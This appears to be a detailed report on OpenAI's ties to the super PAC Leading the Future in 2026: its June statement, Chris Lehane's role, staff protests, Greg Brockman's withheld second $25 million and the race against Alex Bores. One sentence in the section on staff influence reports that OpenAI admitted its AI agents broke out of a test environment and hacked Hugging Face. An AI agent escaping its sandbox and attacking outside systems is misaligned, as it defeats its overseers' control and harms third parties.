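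## OpenAI's statement and the evidence of its ties to Leading the Future

OpenAI published its statement on June 1, 2026, two days before Sam Altman was due on Capitol Hill. He planned to meet congressional leaders from both parties and Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a national wealth fund to take half the equity of the leading AI companies. The news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was also preparing its own policy framework. OpenAI had particular reason that week not to want lawmakers to think that Leading the Future (LTF) spoke for it.

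Brockman had already denied on May 28 that OpenAI was funding LTF, saying the money came from him and Anna, Gizmodo reported. At a tense meeting in May, employees had pressed the company to explain its relationship with LTF.

In the post, OpenAI made claims about money and influence. Outsiders can check most of the claims about money because donations to super PACs are publicly recorded. Most of the argument since June has been about influence, which leaves much less of a public record.

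### Gifts from the company itself

OpenAI wrote that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that it had no employee-funded PAC. The limited evidence in LTF's filings is consistent with this, since they list no money from OpenAI. The committee reported no new donations for July to September, as Hashim and Irwin noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

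Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), nonetheless named OpenAI among the companies and people who had given a combined total of more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors. Because that total combines corporate money from Anthropic with personal gifts from Brockman, Altman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, it cannot show that OpenAI itself gave anything.

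OpenAI's claim about candidates is less significant than it seems, because companies generally cannot legally donate to federal candidates. OpenAI spends its political money mainly on lobbying under its own name. According to the Revolving Door Project, it spent $1.02 million lobbying Congress in the first quarter of 2026.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the policy to staff in February, the week Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a political group. According to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, he told CNN that OpenAI was not giving to PACs or 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. That reason is sensible because a super PAC's donors do not formally run it. But Brockman's gift brought OpenAI much of the public blame for LTF's spending without giving it the control Lehane wanted.

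The policy may not have been entirely voluntary either. Federal contractors may not give to political committees, including super PACs, according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024). The ban begins when contract negotiations start or when the government asks for proposals, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is complete. OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract on February 27, 2026, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (2026). A gift from OpenAI to LTF would therefore probably have been illegal by the time of the June statement.

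Whether OpenAI may legally donate could depend on which OpenAI company signed the contract. The law firm Taft explains in *Contractor Campaign Contributions Post-Citizens United* that the FEC has treated a contractor's parent company and its subsidiaries as separate entities. If a subsidiary holds the contract, the parent may still be free to give.

In June, OpenAI presented its lack of super PAC donations as a choice that set it apart from other technology companies, but the ban may have left it no choice for at least the previous three months. Its decision not to have an employee-funded PAC was voluntary, since Taft notes that contractors may pay the running costs of such a fund. OpenAI also promised to be transparent if its approach changed, but it probably cannot donate to a federal super PAC while its Pentagon contract lasts.

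None of this makes the Brockmans' gifts illegal, because the ban leaves a contractor's officers and employees free to give their own money. The ban is also a weak deterrent. The FEC fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 over a $300,000 super PAC donation in the 2020 election cycle, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*. Craig Holman, who lobbies on campaign finance for the consumer group Public Citizen, told the newspaper that enforcement was "rare" even in clear cases.

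### How personal the Brockmans' gifts were

OpenAI wrote that the Brockmans had supported LTF "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company". The gifts were personal in a legal sense, since the filings show that the couple gave the money in their own names and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI supplied or repaid it.

Brockman gave his own money, but the purpose of the donations was less separate from OpenAI. After he spoke to *Wired* in February, the magazine's Max Zeff reported, in a passage quoted by Obsolete, that he saw the donations as serving OpenAI's founding mission. Lehane, the company's chief lobbyist, also told *Wired* that he had advised Brockman about his political spending "in a very general way". Brockman could do all of this in a private capacity, but it is easy to see why others would struggle to separate the donations from his role as OpenAI's president.

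Teddy Schleifer, who covers political money for *The New York Times*, argued in a comment quoted by Obsolete that an executive's personal donation lets a company "have it both ways", because it can disown the gift or claim credit for it as convenient. He thinks this ambiguity is the reason for such gifts, but he gave no example of OpenAI claiming credit.

People in Washington may attribute LTF's positions to OpenAI, however, even if the company has not asked for this. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist there, wrote that people in the city regarded LTF as "the real voice of OpenAI". He had heard congressional offices say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what LTF wanted, because OpenAI's executives fund it. Kasten was replying to Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, who had argued that LTF and the company's global affairs team held opposite views on some issues. They could both be right,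 since LTF and OpenAI may disagree on particular bills while a busy congressional aide who knows only where the money came from assumes that they agree.

The June statement helped counter that assumption. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, was pleased that employees could now show congressional staff a post in which the company disowned outside groups. The statement also made it harder for OpenAI to claim credit for LTF's successes later. But a lawmaker could still reasonably worry about offending a company whose president had given LTF $25 million.

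### Chris Lehane and the founding of LTF

Lehane's role is the largest omission from OpenAI's statement. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that he, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, took part in early conversations about the need for "industry-friendly policies". LTF grew out of those talks. *Wired* later reported that Lehane "helped set up" the group.

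An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year" but said that he had no current involvement, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Lehane told *Wired* that he was not involved in LTF's daily work or decisions and had given the group no feedback since its launch.

OpenAI wrote in the June post that employees were free to advise political organisations in their personal capacities. That does not fit Lehane's case well, because he runs OpenAI's policy work and was advising on a group meant to influence AI policy, so he had the same interests in either capacity.

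Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Josh Vlasto as one of LTF's two leaders. This claim is second-hand, and its sources are unnamed. OpenAI and LTF both declined to deny it when Transformer asked, which makes it more credible but does not confirm it. It is also plausible because the two men had worked together before. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, says Lehane effectively created the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, where Vlasto was the main spokesman.

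If Lehane did choose Vlasto, he shaped LTF far more than a consultant who answered a few questions would have, since Vlasto and Zac Moffatt make its decisions. But OpenAI's claim that it "does not direct" LTF could still be true, because choosing Vlasto in 2025 is different from directing him in 2026.

Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, said he understood that LTF would not exist in its current form without Lehane and that Lehane could shut it down in that form. He asked people to correct him if either was wrong. Obsolete notes that nobody did, though silence on social media is weak evidence. It is also doubtful that Lehane could shut LTF down, because he had no obvious way to stop a committee that already held more than $50 million and whose leaders had no formal duty to obey him.

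Brockman had more influence over LTF because it was expecting another $25 million from him and Anna. Until he decided against that gift, LTF had good reason to tell him what it was doing and to listen if he objected. OpenAI's claim to have no "visibility into their operations" is therefore the weakest in the post. It holds only if what Brockman learned as a donor does not count as something OpenAI knew. A company can make that distinction in principle, but it is difficult to maintain when the donor helps run the company.

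### What Nathan Leamer told Transformer

The most direct challenge to OpenAI's account came from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the LTF network's 501(c)(4). On May 3, 2026, he told Transformer by text message that "four separate entities" were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them".

Transformer later asked Leamer how he, Moffatt, Vlasto and Lehane divided the work. He replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who "run LTF which funds my crew". Obsolete dates Leamer's comment about OpenAI to June, but Transformer, which received the messages, dates it to almost a month before OpenAI's statement, so he was not responding to the statement. He gave no sign that he thought he was revealing a secret.

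OpenAI, Brockman and LTF have all issued denials, which cover slightly different things:

| Date in 2026 | Who made the denial | What they denied |
|---|---|---|
| February | Lehane, to CNN | That OpenAI was giving to PACs or 501(c)(4) groups |
| May | OpenAI, to *Wired* | Funding or otherwise supporting LTF or Build American AI |
| May 28 | Brockman | That OpenAI was funding LTF |
| June 1 | OpenAI, in its post | Donating to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and directing LTF |
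| June | LTF, to Transformer | That OpenAI had ever funded LTF or any affiliated group |
| June | OpenAI, to Transformer | That OpenAI or the Brockmans had given to or been involved with Build American AI |

The June 1 post doesn't mention 501(c)(4) groups, although Lehane had included them in February. Someone who read only the post might suspect that the omission was deliberate. The statements to *Wired* and Transformer mostly resolve this, because they address Build American AI by name. Jesse Hunt, LTF's spokesperson, gave the broadest denial, saying that OpenAI had never funded any super PAC or 501(c)(4) in the network.

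LTF has to report its donors to the FEC, and its reports list no direct gift from OpenAI. FEC filings cannot be used to check the part of Hunt's denial that covers Build American AI, because a 501(c)(4) does not have to publish its donors.

### Loose talk, a hidden gift or informal influence

Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, as many people do. When LTF launched, Moore's *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (2025) carried a summary naming OpenAI itself among the group's funders. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) called OpenAI a "top political spender" and said the company backed a super PAC that was clearly LTF. QuitGPT's organisers go further and name ChatGPT as one of those running the super PAC.

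Leamer's second message supports this reading. He described money going from the funders to LTF and from LTF to Build American AI. If OpenAI had given money this way, LTF would have had to report it. LTF instead reported Brockman as the donor, with OpenAI listed as his employer. Anyone at LTF who thought of donors by company would naturally have called that contribution OpenAI's.

Still, Leamer ran Build American AI and had more reason than a headline writer to know who funded it. He also wrote of "entities" and "corporate funders", terms that don't fit a married couple. A second possibility is therefore that OpenAI gave the group money and did not disclose it.

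Build American AI must have received tens of millions of dollars from donors other than LTF, whose identities are not public. It had about $50 million in cash at the end of August, after it had already paid for advertising. Apart from transfers to its two partisan super PACs and the Florida committee, LTF had paid out only about $9 million by the eve of the election, including its own running costs.

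The law would have made such a gift easy to hide. The Washington Examiner, discussing Anthropic, described how a federal contractor could give anonymously to a 501(c)(4), which could then donate to a super PAC. According to Holman, this would be illegal if the contractor earmarked the money for the super PAC, but the FEC tends to ignore indirect violations.

However, an unknown donor could equally be Andreessen Horowitz, its founders or someone who has never appeared in the story, so the donor's anonymity is not evidence against OpenAI in particular. OpenAI and LTF both flatly denied the claim in Leamer's message, and several people in both organisations would probably know if those denials were false. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and already had angry employees looking for a connection to LTF. A secret gift would have been a large risk for a company whose president had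 already given $25 million legally and in public. A hidden gift remains possible, but no public document supports it.

Informal influence does not require a donation from OpenAI. Leamer's claim that the funders "have a say" could be accurate even if he named the wrong funder, because Brockman was president of OpenAI whether the payment was in his name or the company's. Hunt told Transformer that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions about candidates, policy and operations. That is also compatible with Leamer's account, because the two could make every decision themselves after listening to the donors they depend on.

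Leamer probably used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, and the "say" was probably the informal influence that a political group ordinarily gives its largest donors. The shorthand would still be awkward for OpenAI, because its employees had to persuade congressional offices that Brockman's money was separate from the company's politics, when the head of an LTF affiliate apparently did not separate them himself.

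### The shift on state laws

If OpenAI influenced LTF, the influence would most likely show in the two groups' positions on state AI laws. In 2025 those positions had looked similar, since both groups supported federal preemption. OpenAI also fought state regulations in that period, according to Transformer's profile of Lehane, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*.

In spring 2026 OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Its support for the first bill had disappointed some of its employees. OpenAI suggested that SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could together set the standard for a federal law. Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism". Semafor described the plan as getting key states to pass uniform laws, which would act as a national framework until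 Congress wrote one.

On May 28, soon after OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 and the bill had passed, Build American AI, which is part of LTF's network, also supported it. LTF endorsed the RAISE Act as well, even though it had spent millions of dollars opposing the act's author, Alex Bores.

The order of events suggests influence, and so does the position of LTF's other main funder, Andreessen Horowitz. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. If LTF had simply followed Andreessen Horowitz, it would have opposed both bills too. Transformer inferred that LTF was trying to satisfy two sets of backers whose views were diverging.

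But there are other good explanations. Build American AI lost nothing by endorsing a bill that had already passed. LTF was opposing Bores in that June's Democratic primary, and its support for the law he wrote made it harder for him to present the group as an enemy of all AI regulation. OpenAI and LTF also both faced voters who increasingly wanted AI rules, so they could have made similar moves without either one following the other.

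The match was also incomplete. Gizmodo reported that Build American AI criticised the part of the Illinois bill that required outside audits of the most advanced models. The group thought such audits could be valuable if professionals did them properly, but warned that they might become politicised or be left to officials who knew too little about AI. Transformer reported no such reservation from OpenAI. Build American AI's endorsement of the bill was therefore rather limited, since an audit requirement is one of the stronger parts of a safety law.

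By September, OpenAI and LTF had visibly diverged. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasted Lehane's state-by-state strategy with the super PAC's continued spending on preemption. By then Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give more, so LTF had less reason to accommodate him. The timing is consistent with his money having bought some influence, but equally consistent with LTF having supported the state laws as an election tactic from the start.

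The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because OpenAI still wanted national rules when it turned to the states. It wanted a few similar state laws to become the model for a federal one, whereas LTF wanted Congress to act first and override the states. Both approaches would spare AI companies from having to follow dozens of different laws. In 2026, OpenAI accepted that the common rules might be fairly strict, while LTF accepted this only in part.

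### The criticism of astroturfing

In the June post, OpenAI also condemned astroturfing, the practice of disguising paid advocacy as grassroots support. It wrote that groups working on AI policy should "be honest about whom they represent". OpenAI did not name any group in that sentence, but it came shortly after the passage on LTF, and Jain read it as a criticism of LTF's tactics. Days later, Build American AI acknowledged that an outside vendor had run several anonymous accounts on X, which seemed to support the criticism.

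Lehane had already distanced OpenAI from these methods, telling the publication WP Intelligence that the company was not "so much into the tactics". His objection would carry more weight if he had made it to LTF, but he told *Wired* that he had given the group no feedback since it launched. He may have kept quiet so that nobody could accuse OpenAI of directing LTF. But this left the company in the odd position of criticising LTF to reporters and employees while apparently saying nothing to the people who could change its methods.

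Lehane's reported link to Vlasto makes that silence more awkward. When Taylor Lorenz investigated the influencers paid to warn about China, the agency running the campaign told her that it reported directly to Vlasto. The influencer campaign was therefore tied to LTF's leadership, whether or not the anonymous accounts were.

OpenAI has also used aggressive methods itself. Transformer's profile of Lehane reports that the company sent subpoenas to critics. It did so openly, so this was not astroturfing and met the standard OpenAI set in June of making its case "in our own name".

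By October Altman was criticising the industry's political spending for a different reason. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reported that he thought it had failed. That view does not imply that he objected to how LTF campaigned.

### Whether OpenAI lied

The Tech Oversight Project accused OpenAI of "outright lies about the role it played in creating Leading the Future" and called the super PAC the "brainchild" of Lehane. The group's executive director, Sacha Haworth, argued that a super PAC conceived by OpenAI's strategist and launched by its president must be doing the company's bidding.

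The accusation is flawed because OpenAI wrote in the June post, in the present tense, that it "does not direct" LTF, and made no claim about who created the group. Evidence about meetings in 2025 cannot show that this statement was false in June 2026. The Revolving Door Project was slightly more careful and wrote that the statement "seemingly contradicts" the *Journal*'s report about Lehane's early conversations, but it does not contradict that report, for the same reason.

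Calling Leading the Future Lehane's "brainchild" also goes beyond the public evidence. The *Journal* named three people in the early talks, including one from Andreessen Horowitz, and nobody has shown that the idea was Lehane's. Haworth's claim that OpenAI opposes the strongest safety laws was at least partly out of date, since the company had just endorsed SB 315. Only weeks before, however, it had been supporting a liability shield.

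A later statement is easier to dispute than anything in the post. OpenAI's spokesperson told Transformer that neither the company nor the Brockmans had "been involved with" Build American AI. The same article reported that Lehane was among those who advised on creating the whole network, including Build American AI. If that is right and Lehane's advice counts as the company's involvement, OpenAI's denial is false. The spokesperson admitted that he had advised on "the PAC" but did not mention the non-profit. The evidence does not show that OpenAI lied, because it does not show that the company knew its denial was false.

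The case that OpenAI misled people by omission is much stronger. It published the post to answer questions about its relationship with LTF, and asked readers to hold it to "a high standard". The post described Brockman's donation, which was already public, but didn't mention that Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had helped set up the group. The press had reported his role, but a reader who relied on the post would have thought that the couple's money was the only link. The employees who pressed for an explanation in May had put their questions to Lehane, and OpenAI published the answer under the heading of Global Affairs, the department he runs.

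## Staff protests and the second $25 million

OpenAI staff were complaining about the company's connection with Leading the Future (LTF) by February 2026, three months before employees questioned Chris Lehane about it in May. Lehane explained to staff in February why the company itself would not give to super PACs. He later told *Wired* that OpenAI had tried repeatedly to make this clear, including in internal blog posts, according to Obsolete.

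Such posts were unlikely to end the argument, because they addressed only whose money LTF was spending, and critics also cared what it was spent on. They saw the gift as an effort by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation, which a company president can try to do with personal money.

### From the May meeting to Brockman's message

The public account of the May meeting comes from one unnamed employee, who told Transformer that the meeting was tense and that staff pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with LTF. Employees had also complained to Lehane's department about some of OpenAI's own policy decisions, so a promise from Greg Brockman to stop donating would have addressed only some of their objections.

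Lovely reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the public statement for employees on June 1. The discussion continued the next day, when Kwon replied to a critic and played down the Brockmans' money as a fraction of LTF's funds. Their money made up roughly a third of the funds, as The Tech Oversight Project pointed out that week, which is a large share for a committee with only two major donors.

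The statement pleased some of the people who had asked for it. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, wrote that he was happy OpenAI had published it and that "personally I really dislike a lot of things I've heard about LTF." Shantanu Jain also welcomed it, as something to show congressional staff. Both liked that it put some distance between OpenAI and the super PAC, and neither was defending LTF.

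Other employees had publicly defended the company before the statement. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, wrote that he knew of no relationship between the company, "as a company", and Alex Bores, the New York Democrat whom LTF was trying to defeat. He added that he did not expect to convince his critic that the distinction meant anything. Staff therefore disagreed, with some thinking outsiders were confusing two separate organisations and others thinking OpenAI's leaders were hiding behind the separation.

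On June 11, Brockman addressed the staff himself in a Slack message that *The New York Times* later obtained. He wrote that he felt terrible about LTF becoming "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife Anna had "no plans to donate more at this time". Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, also quotes him as saying he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He may have meant changing the mood inside OpenAI. If he meant changing LTF's behaviour, he evidently thought he had some influence over the group, which would be hard to reconcile with the company's claim ten days earlier that it had no visibility into the group's operations.

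Transformer published its article on OpenAI and LTF on the same day. The article included Nathan Leamer's claim that OpenAI was one of his funders. This gave staff who had felt reassured on June 1 a new reason for doubt, and gave Brockman a new reason to write to them. No public account establishes whether he wrote before or after the article was published.

### The risk of losing researchers to Anthropic

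Another argument against the link with LTF was commercial, since OpenAI's politics could drive researchers to Anthropic. OpenAI cannot easily replace the people who build its models. Obsolete, Lovely's newsletter, argued in September that this scarcity gives them "substantial leverage over their employers". It added that OpenAI would count it as a victory if its staff stopped feeling responsible for LTF, even if nobody else believed the company. Zhao Li of New York University, who studies corporate political activity, made a similar point to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describing these employees as people with strong opinions, money to give and, presumably, secure jobs.

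Anthropic is the obvious place for protesting OpenAI staff to go. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a network that supports safeguards in the fight over AI rules. Mission Local found that five Anthropic employees together gave the network another $2.2 million, including Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety research until he resigned in 2024.

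But Leike left more than a year before LTF existed, so his move shows only that such a move was possible. The employees who gave money to oppose LTF in the summer of 2026 still worked at OpenAI at the time. Anthropic also has drawbacks for someone who dislikes corporate money in politics, since it gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning about the dangers of AI.

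The threat could still have worked without anyone leaving. Brockman needed researchers to stay and work hard, and he was taking on a larger role in running the company that summer. A manager in that position may give up a donation to prevent resignations. That would plausibly explain why he wrote to the staff, though he did not mention resignations in the sentences that have become public.

### What employees gave to the other side

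In July 2026, campaign finance records showed that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, LTF's smaller rival. *Wired* broke the story two days before Fearn (2026) reported it in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of the $215,000 known to have come from employees, so some coverage was misleading in describing them as pooling their money. Three safety researchers, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave $5,000 each. Guardrails said at least three more employees had given, but their names had not yet appeared in its filings.

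Cerón Uribe had worked at OpenAI for four years on reducing the harm AI might do to society. In a statement to *Wired*, which Fast Feed reproduced, he worried that this research would "have gone to waste" unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable. He named Brockman as one of the technology billionaires who had funded LTF "to keep AI unregulated", an aim LTF denies. He said his decision to give was easy because Guardrails was pushing back.

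He also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, and smaller sums to three candidates. Fearn puts his total at $428,000 or more. That includes $14,000 for Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat running for Congress, twice the usual $7,000 limit for one donor. Wiener's campaign may have had to return some of it.

Many more employees gave directly to candidates than to Guardrails. In filings through June 2026, Mission Local counted 16 who gave Bores a combined $86,000 and 17 who gave Wiener $93,000. Both groups averaged more than $5,000 per donor, not far below that limit. According to Fearn, Transformer counted about $220,000 in direct donations, including gifts to Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat.

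| Gifts from OpenAI employees | Amount | Relative to the Brockmans' $25 million for LTF |
|---|---|---|
| Cerón Uribe to Guardrails | $200,000 | 0.8% |
| Wu, Steele and Wolfe to Guardrails | $15,000 | 0.06% |
| Cerón Uribe to Dream NYC | $200,000 | 0.8% |
| All employees to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel | about $220,000 | 0.9% |
| Total | about $635,000 | 2.5% |

Cerón Uribe alone accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The direct gifts are a better guide to how widely staff shared his view, but they came from a few dozen people at most, in a company of several thousand. They are also an imperfect measure of opposition to LTF, because Bores was the only one of the three candidates targeted by the network's attack advertising. Employees had other reasons to support Wiener, who had written a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's leaders opposed and who represents San Francisco, where many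 employees live.

Guardrails reported receipts of $741,778 up to June 30, while its opponent, LTF, had reported $75.8 million, about a hundred times as much. Like LTF, Guardrails had advertised a figure well above its filings. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it at its launch in June as a $5 million group of technology workers and unions. The group hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections.

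Cerón Uribe and Wu supplied more than a quarter of the money Guardrails had reported raising by the end of June. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reports that the group spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores, who lost his primary in June, and that in October it began opposing AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts.

The donors' names probably helped Guardrails more than the amounts they gave. OpenAI safety researchers were publicly opposing LTF, a group their company's president had helped to fund. Guardrails also expected to list as a donor John O'Farrell, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner who had accused former colleagues of using LTF to "intimidate politicians" who took too close an interest in governing AI.

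Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, saw the donations as an encouraging sign for OpenAI. She told Fearn that employees seemed to feel able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". That seems right, at least in part. Cerón Uribe's name would have appeared in a public filing anyway, as the law requires, but he chose to explain himself to a reporter and criticise Brockman by name.

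OpenAI applied the same rule to both sides. When reporters asked about the employees' gifts, the company referred them to its June post, which treats all political activity by staff as personal. The rule is fair, but it suits a researcher's donations better than a president's, because congressional aides are unlikely to think that Guardrails speaks for OpenAI just because Cerón Uribe works there.

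Wolfe probably gave in July, since Guardrails said his gift would appear in a later filing than the one for the period ending June 30. By then he had praised OpenAI's statement, and Brockman had told staff that he did not plan to give LTF any more, but Wolfe gave to LTF's opponent anyway. The first $25 million was still paying for LTF's campaigns despite the statement and the June message.

### Whether employees forced Brockman to back down

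In an October headline, Lovely credited employees with forcing Brockman to back down. He had argued in the newsletter a month earlier that researchers had this kind of power, so the Slack messages confirmed his existing view. They are still the best available evidence of what people inside OpenAI were telling each other, but the dates support his claim less strongly than the headline suggests.

The second $25 million was due by March 31, 2026, but did not arrive. Later events cannot explain why the Brockmans missed that date.

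| Possible cause | When it happened | Before the payment was late? |
|---|---|---|
| LTF's campaign against Bores | Late 2025 to June 2026 | Yes |
| Staff complaints | From February 2026 at the latest | Yes |
| The QuitGPT boycott | From February 2026 | Yes |
| The tense meeting with Lehane | May 2026 | No |
| Kwon's exchange with employees | June 1 and 2, 2026 | No |
| News of staff gifts to Guardrails | July 2026 | No |

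The last of these came too late to influence even Brockman's June message, since Guardrails itself launched publicly about a week after he sent it. The employees' donations may have made it more embarrassing for him to change his mind, but news of them cannot have led to his original decision.

The February complaints came early enough that Brockman, if he knew about them, could have held back the payment in March to see whether the anger would pass. The headline would then be broadly right, but the pressure would have started before its best-known episodes. However, there is much less public evidence about the February complaints than about the May meeting, and none of it links them to the payment.

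The boycott could explain the missed date at least as well. QuitGPT attacked Brockman's donations throughout February, and the Pentagon deal brought it far more supporters at the start of March. If the couple had paid LTF in March, the committee would have had to disclose the payment in April, giving the campaign another $25 million to criticize. That would have been a good reason to wait.

The boycott is a weaker explanation for Brockman's decision in June. He told his staff but never the public, who learned of it from the *Times* on September 30. If he had been trying to win back customers, he would have wanted them to know. He may have kept quiet to avoid offending LTF's other backers or the White House, but this evidence suggests he most wanted to reassure his colleagues.

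A third explanation, from one unnamed source, is that Brockman disliked LTF's campaign against Bores. That would fit his remark in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. LTF had been attacking Bores since late 2025, so Brockman had time to object before the payment was due. However, he did not mention Bores in the published part of his message, and the account is convenient for him because it presents the decision as his own judgment rather than a response to pressure.

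The couple may also simply have been slow at first. LTF had plenty of cash at the end of March, so it did not urgently need more. But Andreessen Horowitz had paid its second instalment in February, so the committee was evidently still collecting what it expected from its main donors. In April, LTF still expected the Brockmans' money. If its information was good, the couple had delayed the payment by then but had not refused it.

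The employees may have influenced Brockman. The payment was late in April, and by June 11 he had no plans to make it. The May meeting and the June exchange with Kwon both took place in that period. In his message to staff, he said he felt terrible about the distraction for people at OpenAI. He was writing to annoyed colleagues, so he may have exaggerated how much their concerns counted. But this is the only explanation he is known to have given, and the couple's representatives declined to give the *Times* another.

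Most likely, Brockman held the money back in March, for reasons that may have included the boycott, the first complaints and the Bores campaign, and pressure from staff in May and June then persuaded him not to send it. "Persuaded" is easier to defend than "forced", because the employees had no control over his money and he could have kept giving if he was willing to face more arguments at work. Persuading him would still be an unusual success. It would have cost LTF $25 million, more than a hundred times what the employees gave Guardrails.

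Their influence over OpenAI's wider politics is harder to judge. Yildirim reported that in September Lehane said the company was backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI laboratories. This is close to what the safety researchers wanted, but OpenAI had strong reasons to support such rules whatever its staff thought. By then it had admitted that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was also backing a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans to work with local politicians to prevent bans on new data centres.

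### Whether the Brockmans have given since

Brockman's statement that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" left him free to resume giving to LTF without breaking a promise. The *Times* and other outlets described him as backing out of the second gift, which is a fair summary of what had happened by September but implies a more final decision than he had announced.

The filings so far show no new gift. LTF's receipts up to June 30 were only about $700,000 higher than the contributions it had reported by the end of March, so $25 million cannot have arrived in the second quarter. The committee reported no new donations for the third quarter. The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards* (2026), a newsletter article from October 22, is not a strong source, but it still put Brockman's support for LTF at $25 million, which matches the filings. A gift in the final weeks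 before the election, or after it, would appear only in later reports.

LTF had little need for more money by then. According to Bot Mutiny, its network still reported $34 million in cash in late October, more than the Brockmans had withheld.

A gift to Build American AI, the network's non-profit, would not appear in the filings, though there is no evidence that the couple have made one. Brockman's message, as published, covers only LTF, so it does not rule out another gift from the couple to MAGA Inc.

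## What the money achieved in the 2026 elections

The Brockmans supplied about a third of the money that Leading the Future (LTF) raised for the 2026 elections. The network spent more trying to defeat Alex Bores than it spent on any other race. Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district, New York's 12th, is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the June 23 Democratic primary was almost certain to win the seat.

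### The race against Alex Bores

LTF announced in November 2025 that it would try to stop Bores. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, the group called this payback for his work on the state bill and promised to oppose other politicians who did the same. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that LTF objected mainly to the stricter version of the RAISE Act that Bores had wanted.

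Think Big, LTF's Democratic arm, spent about $8.2 million against Bores. His supporters spent more than twice as much, though published figures vary with what they include. Politico put Public First's share at roughly $12 million just after the primary, while Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts it at about $15 million. With other super PACs included, the total spent for Bores was $19.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*.

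Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote, so LTF achieved its stated aim. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Politico that supporters of regulation were trying to spin an embarrassing loss. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), he also thinks such spending is partly meant to warn other politicians that they can expect the same treatment if they push for AI rules without the industry's input.

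LTF's election-night statement did not mention Bores. When Axios asked about his loss for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Josh Vlasto, one of LTF's leaders, said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

LTF punished Bores for writing the RAISE Act, but it did not reduce the number of people in Congress who want laws of that kind. The winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, whom OpenAI was about to hire as its head of strategic futures, wrote that it would not be "crazy" to argue that LTF should have backed Bores.

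Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" for his network but a "strategic victory" for the wider AI safety lobby, because it had shown how much money the lobby could raise. That matters because LTF relies on frightening politicians, and a candidate who expects $19 million of support has less reason to fear $8 million of attacks. Carson also credited his side's super PACs with making OpenAI distance itself from LTF, but there is better evidence that OpenAI's own staff caused it.

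Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before LTF got involved, and that the backlash to its attacks brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores became far better known. But candidates often gain support as a campaign goes on, and $19 million of spending in his favour could explain much of his rise. LTF's attacks may have helped him mainly by attracting that money.

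It is also unclear whether Bores lost because of the attacks. In a race this close, $8 million could have made the difference, but so could the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed in support of Lasher, who had been the favourite anyway.

### Public First and its donors

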